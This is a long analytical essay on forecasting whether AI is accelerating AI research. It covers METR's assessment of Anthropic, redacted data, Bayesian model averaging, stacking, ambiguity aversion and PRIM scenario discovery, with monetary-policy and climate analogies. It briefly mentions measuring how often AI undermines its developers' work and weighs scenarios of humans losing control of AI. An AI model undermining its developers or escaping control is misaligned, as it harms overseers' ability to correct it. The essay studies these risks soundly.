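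METR and Naam could both be right, since progress on well-specified tasks may have doubled in speed while progress on messy ones stayed slow. This pattern would fit the possibility, raised in the last section, that AI progress accelerates only in narrow, easily checked skills. It would also fit the early stage of an explosion, if the messy tasks take longer to automate.

Naam also points out that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than such extrapolations predict. But slow growth would not show that AI contributes little to research. If ideas are getting harder to find, a company needs more and more research effort to keep up the same pace, and AI could supply much of that effort without any acceleration appearing in the data.

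### Different models fit the same early data

New evidence has not settled the disagreement partly because the same measurements can support several explanations. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay, a user of the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's chart and showed that the data fit quite well if Anthropic's Mythos models brought a one-off jump and progress afterwards ran 1.63 times as fast as before. The difference from METR's figure of 1.9 matters because a one-off jump is not self-reinforcing.

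The evidence does rule out some explanations. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a jump with no change in the underlying rate could explain the data if we looked only at public models. The unreleased models in METR's data don't fit that explanation. So data can settle some disputes about the recent past, though only a company's internal data could settle this one.

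A similar dispute concerns the length of tasks that AI can complete. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that this length has been doubling roughly every four months, whereas it previously doubled every seven. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's data, finds a similar speedup but predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the fast growth to companies rapidly shifting compute to reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error. This shift can't continue once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the total. METR's finding about training compute does not by itself rule out this explanation for the index, because a company can move compute between stages of training while the total grows as before.

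People also need a model to work out what a measurement implies about the future. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, starts from the estimate that AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. Training compute contributes to that pace and has not sped up, so software progress must be about 2 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra then assumes that researchers' work and experimental compute matter about equally in a simple model with σ = 1, which means researchers' output must have risen by the square of the software speedup, or 4 to 9 times. Allowing for ideas getting harder to find raises this to roughly 10 times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff informally report. If this compounds, Cotra writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

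A different assumption about σ reverses the conclusion. In the last section's example with σ = 0.5, unlimited labour could at most double research effort, so no increase in researchers' output could make software progress 2.5 times as fast. Anyone who accepts that ceiling must conclude that the benchmarks exaggerate the acceleration or that something other than AI labour caused much of it. METR's estimate is some evidence against such a low ceiling, but only for people who trust both the estimate and the guess about AI's share.

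Even good measurements of the current pace are of little help in predicting whether it will last. Suppose AI has automated all AI research, and compare the last section's examples of r = 1.2, where progress accelerates, and r = 0.8, where it slows. After software efficiency doubles once, its growth rate is 7% higher than at the start in the first example and 10% lower in the second. METR had a year of data on the faster period and still got an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so a difference this small would be very hard to detect. After four doublings, the two growth rates differ by a factor of 2, which would be hard to miss. But four doublings, which would take two years at the old pace, take less than five months in both examples.

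### Secrecy

The redacted material includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. This is close to the information someone would need to choose between the models described in the last section. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement instead, and METR writes that its researchers and Anthropic's are very unsure what to conclude from the evidence.

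The details a company leaves out of a public report can matter a lot. Anthropic's public risk report from August described a speed-up from AI that was significant but below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

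Outsiders without inside access have to infer a great deal from a few published numbers. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021–2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' effective output, if each line was as good and as concise as before. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

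Companies also decide what evaluators can investigate. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between capabilities and safety. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

### Measures that stop working

A benchmark stops being informative when models get nearly everything right. METR notes that Anthropic's benchmarks are increasingly saturated in this way, which could make progress look slower than it is. Two weeks after the assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

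Wider use of AI can also make it harder to compare people working with AI to people working without it. In the first half of 2025, METR found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers down by 20%. It began a second experiment that August, with more developers and newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that a growing number of developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If the people who benefit most from AI stay away, the experiment underestimates its benefits. METR also could not measure time reliably when developers ran several agents at once.

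Surveys avoid that problem but introduce others. In a survey by METR (2026), participants gave median estimates of a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work and a 3-fold gain in speed. Looking back to March 2025, they estimated a 1.3-fold gain in value, although METR's experiment from about that time had found a slowdown. The comparison is weak evidence because the survey and the experiment covered different people, but METR also gives reasons to doubt the size of the reported gains. METR (2026) also reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that a staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

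### Forecasts that change what happens

Forecasts can also influence the events they predict. The forecast by Lifland and colleagues assumes no deliberate slowdown, but they call for one in the same article. If companies follow that advice and 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, the forecast will remain untested. Anthropic's training delay already creates a small version of this problem. If the company's index rises more slowly in early 2027, a sceptic may attribute this to a bottleneck, while Lifland may attribute it to the delay.

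A forecast can also speed up automation, because a company that expects its competitors to soon automate AI research has a reason to hurry. Toner and colleagues expect competition to push developers to automate as quickly as they can, even if they dislike the consequences. Publishing evidence may have the same effect. Anthropic said it made its redactions to remove information that could accelerate other AI developers. If Anthropic is right, publishing everything would make the models easier to test but might also bring the takeoff closer.

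### How much disclosure could help

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that better data is essential for resolving these uncertainties. It proposes 14 metrics, including how researchers spend their time, how companies divide their compute, how often AI undermines its developers' work, and how much of research spending goes to capital such as chips. No single metric tracks automation perfectly, but several together could offset each other's weaknesses. Companies could start with headcount and spending, which are relatively easy to track.

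They also suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with figures combined across the industry. Regulators could then see the data without giving it to competitors, which would address much of Anthropic's reason for its redactions. The public would still have to trust somebody else's interpretation. OpenAI has shown that a company can publish more, and Naam wants Anthropic to do the same. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. People could therefore reduce secrecy more quickly than the other obstacles.

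Better indicators could distinguish between some of the rival models. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking whether researchers keep finding new kinds of work that AI cannot do, as the expanding pie picture predicts, and how quickly AI progresses from engineering and experiments to generating ideas and directing whole research programmes. But they knew of no benchmarks for the last two skills. Realistic tests would need codebases and records of past experiments that companies keep private. Data on the last two skills may also not appear until shortly before full automation.

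With full access to a company's records, an analyst could probably determine how much AI is speeding up research now, and perhaps rule out the most extreme values of r and σ. But the records would not show what would have happened without a slowdown, or reveal a bottleneck that nobody has reached. The analyst would still need a model to predict how long the acceleration will last.

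## Averaging over the models by their probabilities

A decision maker who can't tell which takeoff model is right may still have a view on how probable each one is. Bayesian model averaging weights each model's predictions by its probability and updates the probabilities as evidence arrives. Brock, Durlauf and West (2003), in *Policy Evaluation in Uncertain Economic Environments*, argue that policymakers should average over models instead of first picking the best one. To judge a policy, policymakers need to know only how much they care about each outcome and how probable the policy makes it, so finding the true model has no value of its own. A policy designed around one model also ignores the chance that the model is wrong.

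The formula is

p(outcome | data) = Σ p(outcome | model, data) × p(model | data)

where the bar means "given" and the sum runs over all the models. The first factor is a model's prediction and the second is its weight. New evidence changes the weights by Bayes' rule:

p(model | data) = p(data | model) × p(model) / Σ [p(data | model) × p(model)]

Here p(model) is the model's prior weight, its weight before the evidence arrived, and p(data | model) is its marginal likelihood. To calculate the marginal likelihood, an analyst works out how probable the data would be under each setting of the model's parameters, then averages the results, giving more weight to settings that seemed more plausible beforehand.

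Suppose two analysts using the payoff table from the first section start with weights of 0.45 for A (bottlenecks), 0.45 for B (steady acceleration) and 0.10 for C (intelligence explosion). An evaluator then publishes a report on the pace of AI research. The first analyst reads it as showing strong acceleration and thinks such a report had a probability of 0.05 if A is right, 0.15 if B is right and 0.30 if C is right. Multiplying these by the prior weights gives 0.0225, 0.0675 and 0.03, and dividing each by their total, 0.12, gives new weights of 0.19, 0.56 and 0.25. The second analyst reads the same report as showing weak acceleration, with likelihoods of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1.

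| | A | B | C | Proceed | Prepare | Stop now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the report | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 81 | 82 | 63 |
| Read as strong acceleration | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 64 | 76 | 65 |
| Read as weak acceleration | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.03 | 90 | 85 | 62 |

The first analyst should choose Prepare and the second should choose Proceed, although they agree on the payoffs and started from the same weights.

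Proceed and Prepare score the same under B, so B's probability doesn't directly affect the choice between them. Prepare scores 55 points more than Proceed under C and 10 fewer under A, so it has the higher average whenever C is more than 10/55, or about 18%, as probable as A. Before the report, the analysts considered C 22% as probable as A, so a report that favoured A over C even slightly would have changed the choice to Proceed.

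### Where the likelihoods come from

Someone has to estimate the likelihoods, and people can disagree about these as much as about the models. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, reconsidered METR's assessment of Anthropic within weeks of largely endorsing it. METR had ruled out training compute as a major cause of the acceleration, but not compute for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more compute for experiments. In a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, doubling the usual growth rate of experimental compute would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24 without any extra help from AI.

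Tadepalli also doubts the reported gains in productivity. In an earlier calculation, Tadepalli had assumed that AI made Anthropic's researchers seven times as fast. If that were true, Anthropic should be willing to lose 98% of its researchers to keep its frontier models. OpenAI asked its own researchers how much of their team's headcount they would give up to use frontier AI instead of the older GPT-5.2, and the median answer was 40%. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a speedup factor of about 1.3. Someone who accepts these arguments would think METR's report only slightly more probable under C than under A, and should hardly change the weights.

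Mowshowitz thinks that many people should have updated months earlier, on what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their internal pace. Anyone who did so should be careful not to count the same evidence twice. If the first analyst had updated on a company's own account, and then applied the same likelihoods again for an evaluator's report based on the same data, the weight on C would rise to 44% instead of 25%.

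Marginal likelihoods also depend on choices that look harmless, such as the width of a prior. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, give the example of a parameter that the data place somewhere between −1 and 1. Priors with scales of 10 and 100 both leave the parameter almost free, so the model's predictions after seeing the data are nearly the same under either. But the wider prior spreads its probability over many more values that fit badly, which cuts the model's weight roughly tenfold. If this happened to C in the example above, the analyst who saw strong acceleration would switch from Prepare to Proceed. Takeoff modellers often give their parameters wide ranges because they know little about them, and this rule would give their models less weight as a result.

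### How much weight on an explosion would change the choice

An analyst can avoid part of this problem by working out which weights make each choice best. If the weight not given to C is split equally between A and B, Prepare has the highest average when C's weight is between about 8% and 60%. Proceed is best below that range, and Stop now is best above it. The limits depend somewhat on how the rest is divided between A and B, but Prepare is best for any division when C's weight is between about 15% and 50%. People whose weights on C all fall in that narrower range don't need to agree on the weights to make this decision.

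A debate in November 2026 between Ege Erdil, now at Google DeepMind, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project shows both the uses and the limits of such thresholds. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. (In the conversation, Erdil said 10–20%.) Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Both thought this difference was not huge and that the world needs a workable plan in either case. The table supports this view, since Prepare comes out best at 10%, 20% and 50% when the remaining probability is split equally, though at 10% it leads Proceed by only one point.

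But they disagreed about whether to pause. Erdil thinks it is too early, while Kokotajlo expects people to lose control of AI unless companies slow down substantially. They also disagreed about how well very capable AIs would treat people, which is a disagreement about the payoffs in the table. If losing control scores −1,000, as in the last example of the first section, and the stopping rule has a 5% chance of failing, Prepare is best only when the weight on C is between about 0.5% and 25%. Prepare is still best at Erdil's 20%, but at Kokotajlo's figure the best choice becomes Stop now. So whether the difference between 20% and 50% matters depends on how bad the worst outcome is, and uncertainty about the payoffs makes the thresholds uncertain too.

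### When the right model is missing

Averaging has a deeper problem if none of the models is right. Statisticians call a set of models "M-closed" if it contains the true one, and "M-open" if they know it doesn't and can't write the true one down. According to *On the Improvement of Predictive Modeling Using Bayesian Stacking* (2024), conventional Bayesian model averaging assumes the set is M-closed, and the usual software makes that assumption by default. Takeoff models are closer to M-open, since every model in the earlier comparison leaves out something its authors consider relevant.

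In an M-open set, more data can make averaging worse. Yao and colleagues explain that the weight eventually collapses onto the model whose predictions are closest to the truth on a standard measure, even if that model is badly wrong. Suppose that half of all months bring fast AI progress, but one model puts the chance of a fast month at 80% and another puts it at 30%. The second is somewhat closer to the truth. If the two start with equal weight, then after 24 months, 12 of them fast, the second model has 96% of the weight and the average forecast is only 32%. After five years, the first model would have almost no weight. The analyst would appear certain, but the forecast would be worse than the simple average of the two models, which is 55%.

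The AI Futures Project faced a similar problem in November 2026, when METR's assessment implied a 1.7-fold speed-up. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the chance of this had been less than 4%. The speed-up put AI progress five months ahead of the group's fast-takeoff scenario, AI 2027. Lifland and colleagues kept the model and its parameter ranges but discarded the runs that did not match the new figure. The remaining runs produced the February 2027 median for a superhuman AI researcher (SAR).

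This filtering is a legitimate Bayesian update of the parameters, but it cannot update the model's structure, because all the surviving runs use the same equations. These runs also come from parameter combinations that the forecasters had considered improbable. If the acceleration had a cause that the model leaves out, the runs would match November's figure for the wrong reason and could go wrong afterwards. When the group also required the runs to match an estimate of 1.2 for May 2026, the predicted dates moved later, because most of the runs that reached 1.7 in November had been climbing faster than the two estimates suggest.

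Lifland and colleagues compared their filtered model with other methods. Anthropic had published data on how much of its research AI can do at each level of automation, and extending that trend gives SAR in late 2027. A second method estimates how much speed-up each additional point on an index of AI capabilities brings. It gives July or December 2027, depending on how much AI was already contributing a year ago. The latest date, mid-2028, comes from staff members' own estimates. Each forecaster combined the dates by judgement rather than by calculating a weighted average.

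An analyst could allow for the missing model by reserving some weight for "something else". Suppose "something else" starts with 10% and the listed models share the other 90%. If November's speed-up had a 4% chance under the listed models and a 30% chance under the unlisted one, observing it raises the weight on "something else" to about 45%. That increase is a useful warning that the list may be incomplete. But the 30% is invented, since nobody can calculate what an unspecified model predicts, and "something else" provides neither a date for SAR nor a payoff for Prepare.

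### Stacking

Yao and colleagues would ideally build a larger model that contains the rival models as special cases. For takeoff, such a model could estimate σ, the elasticity that measures how well researchers can replace chips, from data. That would turn one structural disagreement into a disagreement about a parameter. However, larger models take more work to build and compute, and somebody still has to think of any cause that the rival models leave out.

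As a simpler repair, Yao and colleagues recommend stacking, which chooses the weights that make the combined forecast as accurate as possible. The analyst leaves out one data point at a time, fits every model to the rest, and records the probability that each model gives to the missing point. The weights w, which cannot be negative and must add up to 1, are the ones that maximise

average over data points of log(Σ w × p(left-out point | model, other points))

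In the example of fast and slow months, stacking gives 40% to the first model and 60% to the second, because 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 30% = 50%, which is exactly right. It keeps both models because their errors cancel out. (Neither model has parameters to fit, so leaving out a month doesn't change their predictions.) *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) proposes stacking for a system in which a language model writes the candidate models, since there is no reason to expect any of them to be true.

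Stacking is less helpful for takeoff than this suggests, because it needs many past outcomes to score the models against, and nobody has observed a takeoff. An analyst could instead score the models on monthly or quarterly measures of AI progress, but forecasting those well is only weak evidence that a model is right about what happens after full automation. Models that fit the early data equally well would get more or less arbitrary weights, even if they disagree completely about 2028.

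Stacking weights are also not probabilities that a model is right. In the example, the first model gets a weight of 40% even though both models are false. The weights therefore can't simply go into the payoff table, where the payoffs depend on which model is true. They would be useful for a decision whose payoff depends directly on the quantity the models forecast, such as how much computing power to buy for next quarter.

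### Disliking unknown probabilities

Another approach keeps the models' weights but changes how much a bad result counts. *Model Uncertainty and Policy Evaluation* (Brock, Durlauf and West, 2004) describes the experiment it began with. People can bet on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn that is half black and half red, or from an urn with an unknown mixture, where they may choose the colour. By symmetry the two bets should be equally good, but people tend to value the first more highly. Economists call this preference ambiguity aversion, and the observation is known as the Ellsberg paradox.

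The economists Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji turned this attitude into a formula in 2005, which *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) explains. For each option, the decision maker calculates the expected payoff under each model, transforms it with a function φ, and only then takes the weighted average:

score = Σ weight × φ(expected payoff under the model)

If φ is a straight line, the score ranks the options the same way ordinary averaging does. If φ flattens as payoffs rise, differences between bad results affect the score more than equal differences between good ones. The approach is called smooth because φ has no kinks.

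The second analyst above put only 3% on an explosion, and Proceed beat Prepare by 90 to 85. If φ is the square root, and we square the results to return to the original scale, Proceed still wins, by 87 to 85. With the more strongly curved φ(x) = −e^(−x/20), Prepare wins by 84 to 66. As φ becomes still more curved, the rule approaches worst-case choice, under which Stop now wins. Smooth ambiguity aversion therefore covers the whole range from averaging to the worst case, but the decision maker has to choose how curved φ should be, and data about AI cannot help with that choice.

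Brock and colleagues give a simpler version, which puts a weight of 1 − e on the average and the remaining weight e on the result under the least favourable model. For the same analyst, Prepare is best if e is between about 8% and 82%. Someone who is even slightly averse to ambiguity in this sense should therefore prepare, despite thinking an explosion very unlikely.

None of these methods accounts for a model missing from the list. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) distinguishes ambiguity, where the decision maker assumes that one of the listed models is right but does not know which, from misspecification, where the truth may lie outside the list. A lab that had not listed an intelligence explosion would have no reason to prepare for one, however averse to ambiguity it was.

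### Interest-rate rules tested on rival models

Central banks have a similar problem, because they have to set interest rates while economists disagree about how the economy works. Brock and colleagues compared rules for setting US interest rates in 128 models estimated on data from 1970 to 2002. In the 64 "backward-looking" models, people expect inflation to be what it has recently been. In the 64 "hybrid" models, expectations of future inflation also matter. Within each group, the models differ in how long the effects of past inflation and output last.

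They scored each rule by how much it let inflation and output vary, plus a small penalty for changing interest rates, so lower scores are better. The benchmark was the Taylor rule, which sets the interest rate from current inflation and output alone. They compared it with rules that also use the previous interest rate and were tuned to the most probable model in each group.

In the hybrid models, the tuned rule always beat the Taylor rule. In the backward-looking models, it reduced the loss by about 45% on average but made the economy unstable in 4 of the 64. The data had almost ruled out those four models, leaving them a combined weight of only 0.003. But instability means an infinite loss, which makes the average infinite at any positive weight. Strict averaging would therefore have favored the Taylor rule.

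Brock and colleagues replaced the infinite loss with a finite one. If instability is 20 times as bad as the result of the Taylor rule, the tuned rule still does clearly better. According to their detailed results, instability would have to be about 135 times as bad to make the two rules equal, though they give the figure as about 65 in their text. Anyone who averages over takeoff models with a catastrophic payoff also has to choose how bad to make it. If the payoff for losing control is negative enough, a model with a very small weight can determine the decision, so the analyst has to defend both the payoff and the weight.

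Brock and colleagues also had a reason to distrust their weights. The data favoured the hybrid models by a wide margin, but the researchers had arrived at those models by trying several others and keeping what fitted best. They therefore took the most probable model from each of the two groups, gave the two models equal weight instead of the calculated weights, and tuned a rule to that mixture.

| Rule | Loss in the backward-looking model | Loss in the hybrid model |
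|---|---|---|
| Taylor rule | 23.2 | 24.1 |
| Tuned to the backward-looking model | 12.9 | 9.0 |
| Tuned to the hybrid model | 18.3 | 7.6 |
| Tuned to a half-and-half mixture | 13.2 | 8.3 |

The compromise rule comes within about 2% of the best result in one model and 9% in the other. The exact weights hardly matter, because rules tuned to mixtures that give each model between one quarter and three quarters of the weight stay within about 15% of the best result in both. But a central bank that trusted the hybrid model completely, and was wrong, would have a loss 42% above the best available.

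*The Performance of Forecast-Based Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty* (Levin, Wieland and Williams, 2003) found something similar with five models that reflect continuing disputes about prices and output. Four of them were fitted to US data and were largely consistent with it but behaved quite differently, so the data could not settle which to use. The economists weighted all five equally and looked for the rule with the lowest average loss. This led them to a benchmark rule that did very well in every model. It reacts to current output and to inflation forecasts no more than a year ahead, and it changes interest rates gradually. Rules that relied on longer forecasts were less robust. *Robustness of Simple Monetary Policy Rules under Model Uncertainty*, an earlier study of four models by the same economists, had found that complicated rules fine-tuned to one model typically did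 badly in the other three.

These results are encouraging because averaging produced good policies without anyone having to find the right model. They come from simulations, though, and don't show that a central bank that averages gets better results in the real economy. The five models also share several assumptions, including that people form expectations rationally, and a rule that does well in all five might fail if those assumptions are wrong. The economists also had decades of quarterly data and rules they could adjust by small amounts, whereas the toy decision about AI has only three options, one of which ranges from 100 points to 0 depending on the model.

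### Climate probabilities for a 25-kilometre grid

The British climate projections published in 2009, known as UKCP09, had the harder task of giving planners probabilities for local changes in climate up to 2100, for use in decisions about things like flood defences, transport and water supply. The projections divided the country into a 25-kilometre grid and covered details as specific as the temperature of the warmest summer day. For central London, the central estimate was a 20–30% fall in average summer rainfall under medium emissions.

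*An assessment of the foundational assumptions in high-resolution climate projections* (Frigg, Smith and Stainforth, 2015) examines how the project arrived at these numbers. The project started from a global climate model whose grid cells are hundreds of kilometres across. To save time, it did most of the calculations with a simpler version, in which the ocean is a uniform layer of water without currents. The project's scientists varied the model's uncertain parameters, compared the results with observations, and used statistical methods to estimate the results for combinations they had not run. They then adjusted for structural error, partly by comparing their model with other climate models, and translated the results to the finer grid.

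Frigg and colleagues accept that climate models can show broad patterns, such as the land warming faster than the ocean, but they object to the detailed probabilities. All climate models share some systematic errors, so the differences between them are a poor guide to how far the models are from the real climate. Statistical processing can't supply information that the simulations lack, especially about a future unlike anything in the observations. They conclude that planners should not rely on the projections as probabilities for quantitative decisions.

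The project's briefing report had already given the main argument for such probabilities, which is that a range of possible climates can help planners but is of limited use if nobody can tell them which parts of the range are more likely. This describes planners' needs fairly, but it doesn't show that the models can meet them. Frigg and colleagues criticize only the direct use of the probabilities in decisions and allow that scientists may have other good reasons to calculate them. Projections to 2100 can't be fully tested for decades, so for now the dispute is about the method rather than its results.

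The criticism applies to takeoff models too. Frigg and colleagues cite the argument that an imperfect model's parameters have no correct values to be uncertain about, because the values that work best for one prediction may be wrong for another. So the parameter values that make the AI Futures Model match November 2026 may be wrong for the rest of 2027. And if several takeoff models leave out the same thing, their agreement is weak evidence that they are close to the truth.

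### The case for stating the weights

Bayesians can accept much of this and still argue that a decision maker should write the weights down. Every choice between the options treats some models as more important than others. If the payoffs are right, someone who chooses Proceed acts as if an explosion were less than 18% as probable as bottlenecks, even if they say nobody can estimate those probabilities. Stating the weights lets other people criticise them and helps the decision maker notice when new evidence should change the choice.

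A defender of worst-case choice can reply that someone can choose Stop now without any belief about the probability of an explosion, because the rule would pick it at any probability. Nor can we infer exact weights from a choice. Someone who chooses Prepare, for example, could put any weight from 8% to 60% on C, with the rest split equally between A and B. The Bayesian answer is that, with the same equal split, the gain from Stop now under C outweighs its losses under A and B only if C has a weight above 60%. Someone who thinks C is less probable than that and still wants to stop should say which payoff in the table is wrong.

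This is a good argument for stating the weights openly, but it does not justify making them precise. A range of weights can be criticized too, and it is more honest when nobody can defend a single number. Brock and colleagues recommend that analysts report how a policy does under each model alongside the average, because policymakers may want to know if it does very badly under an improbable model. For Prepare, an analyst could report the average of 82 with the weights (0.45, 0.45 and 0.10), the payoff under each model (90, 80 and 55), and the limits at which the choice would change (8% and 60%).

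## Running thousands of scenarios to find where a plan fails

Model averaging requires a weight for every model, and people who disagree about takeoff usually disagree about the weights too. A decision maker can postpone choosing weights by first identifying the conditions under which each plan would fail. To do this, an analyst builds a scenario ensemble by running the models thousands of times under different assumptions, without estimating how likely any assumption is.

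Bankes (1992), in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, called this approach exploratory modelling. Engineers can trust a digital wind tunnel because they can check its predictions by experiment, but nobody can run the experiments needed to check a model of a world war. Bankes therefore treats each run of such a model as a computational experiment that shows what would follow from a set of assumptions, not what will happen. *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993), the journal article that followed, says that people frequently confuse this use of models with prediction, although exploration requires building models differently.

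Bankes illustrates the confusion with an invented story about the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, who commission a combat simulation that includes everything. It grows to several million lines of code and needs hundreds of thousands of inputs, so the staff can run only a few cases. Critics find unrealistic details, and small changes in the inputs sometimes reverse the result. The project eventually collapses, and work begins on its successor. Bankes recommends instead building several simpler models, each designed for the question at hand, and running them many times to look for conclusions that hold in all the plausible models.

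### Setting up the runs

The analyst lists the uncertain inputs and gives each one a range. A structural disagreement can go on the list as a switch between two sets of equations. For example, researchers can easily substitute for chips in one set but not in the other. Like averaging, this method leaves out any cause that nobody has thought of.

Trying every combination is impractical because nine inputs with ten values each would need a billion runs. Latin hypercube sampling covers the same ranges with far fewer. For 1,000 runs, the computer divides each input's range into 1,000 equal slices, draws one value from each slice, and combines the values of the different inputs at random. This samples every part of every range but leaves most combinations untried, so the analyst can miss a failure that occurs only under a specific combination.

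The analyst then runs each plan in every case and marks the runs in which the plan misses a stated requirement. As with satisficing, the result depends on the requirement. The list of successes and failures is too long to make sense of by reading, so the analyst uses scenario discovery to search it for the few conditions that best describe the failures.

### How PRIM finds the conditions

Most analysts search with the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which Friedman and Fisher published in 1999. PRIM starts with a "box" that contains all the runs. It repeatedly removes a thin slice from the top or bottom of one input's range, or one position if the input is a switch, until few runs are left. Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen (2016), in *Improving scenario discovery for handling heterogeneous uncertainties and multinomial classified outcomes*, recommend choosing the slice whose removal most raises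 the box's failure rate per run removed. The simplest version uses only the failure rate, so it can discard a large part of the data in one step.

Analysts judge a box by its coverage, which is the share of all failures that lie inside it, and its density, which is the share of runs inside it that are failures.

Suppose a company has promised to stop development if it sees a clear sign of danger. The warning time between the sign and the danger could be anything from 4 to 13 months, and the company might need anything from 1 to 10 months to stop. The plan fails if stopping takes longer than the warning time. Running every combination of whole months once takes 100 runs, and the plan fails in 21 of them.

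The plan never fails if the warning time is 10 months or more, or if stopping takes 4 months or less. PRIM peels off these eight slices first. That leaves 36 runs, which include all 21 failures. From then on every slice contains at least one failure, so density can rise only if coverage falls.

| Box | Runs | Failures | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 100 | 21 | 100% | 21% |
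| Warning at most 9 months, stopping at least 5 | 36 | 21 | 100% | 58% |
| Warning at most 8 months, stopping at least 6 | 25 | 19 | 90% | 76% |
| Warning at most 7 months, stopping at least 7 | 16 | 15 | 71% | 94% |
| Warning at most 6 months, stopping at least 7 | 12 | 12 | 57% | 100% |

The analyst has to choose a box from this list. Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, adds interpretability as a third criterion, because a box with two conditions is easier to use than one with six. Improving a box on one criterion generally makes it worse on another, and Bryant knows of no all-purpose formula for the best compromise.

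None of the boxes matches the actual rule, that the plan fails when stopping takes longer than the warning time, because a box can only limit each input separately. Analysts can sometimes get around this by combining inputs before the search. In this example, stopping time minus warning time would separate the failures from the successes perfectly.

### When a renewable-fuel target costs too much

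Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert demonstrated scenario discovery in 2010 on a proposal that the United States get 25% of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. They wanted to know what conditions would make the policy unacceptably expensive. According to Kwakkel and Jaxa-Rozen, Bryant and Lempert took an existing simulation model and varied nine inputs, including the cost of producing biofuel, the supply of cheap biomass and the response of oil production to prices. They used Latin hypercube sampling to generate 882 cases.

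EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, part of the documentation for a free software package, repeats the search on their data, with small numerical differences from the original. The policy was too expensive in 89 of the 882 runs, or about 10%. PRIM found a box that contained nothing but failures, but it covered only 45 of the 89 and needed six conditions. A looser box needed only three:

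- The supply of cheap biomass is below about 756 million tons, in a range from 450 to 1,000.
- Biomass beyond that supply costs at least $150 a ton, in a range from $90 to $200.
- A 10% rise in fuel prices reduces demand for transport fuel by no more than about 4.2%, in a range from 2% to 8%.

Under these conditions the country has to buy a lot of expensive biomass, and people hardly reduce their driving in response. The box contains 95 runs, of which 68 are failures. Those 68 are 76% of all failures (the box's coverage) and 72% of the runs in the box (its density). Outside the box, the policy is too expensive in fewer than 3% of runs.

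PRIM's results had also included a fourth condition, a high cost of turning plant fibre into fuel. The analysts dropped it because a statistical test showed that its apparent contribution could easily be due to chance. Repeating the search on random subsets of the data would not have exposed the problem, since the fourth condition came back in nine of ten repetitions and the other three in all ten. Another algorithm, CART, divides all the runs with a decision tree. Its best box used two of the same three inputs, the response of demand and the price of additional biomass.

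PRIM needs these checks because it tends to overfit, that is, to pick up accidental patterns in a particular set of runs. The slides *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018) list this among its drawbacks. In the repetitions they report for the same nine inputs, shifts in the oil supply reappeared at least half the time, even though they are not among the box's three conditions.

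The study narrows the inquiry from nine uncertain inputs to three and shows which weaknesses a revised policy should fix, but a legislator cannot learn from it how likely the policy is to cost too much. Robust decision making, the subject of the next section, adds the step of revising the policy.

### Five million climate futures

Climate researchers have used the approach on a much larger scale. In *Robust abatement pathways to tolerable climate futures require immediate global action*, Lamontagne, Reed and colleagues (2019) ran an improved version of DICE, a combined model of the climate and the world economy. According to Truthdig's *New Study Calls for ‘Immediate Action’ on Climate Crisis*, they ran 5.2 million scenarios, which differed in population growth, economic development, the economy's dependence on carbon, and how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide.

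Bryant and Lempert tested one policy. Lamontagne and colleagues varied the policy as well, changing how quickly the world increases its efforts to cut emissions, so they could compare the effects of people's choices with those of things nobody controls. They found that the growth rate of those efforts was the main driver of long-term warming, despite the wide ranges for everything else. Aggressive early cuts were very costly and did little about near-term warming, because most of the benefit goes to later generations.

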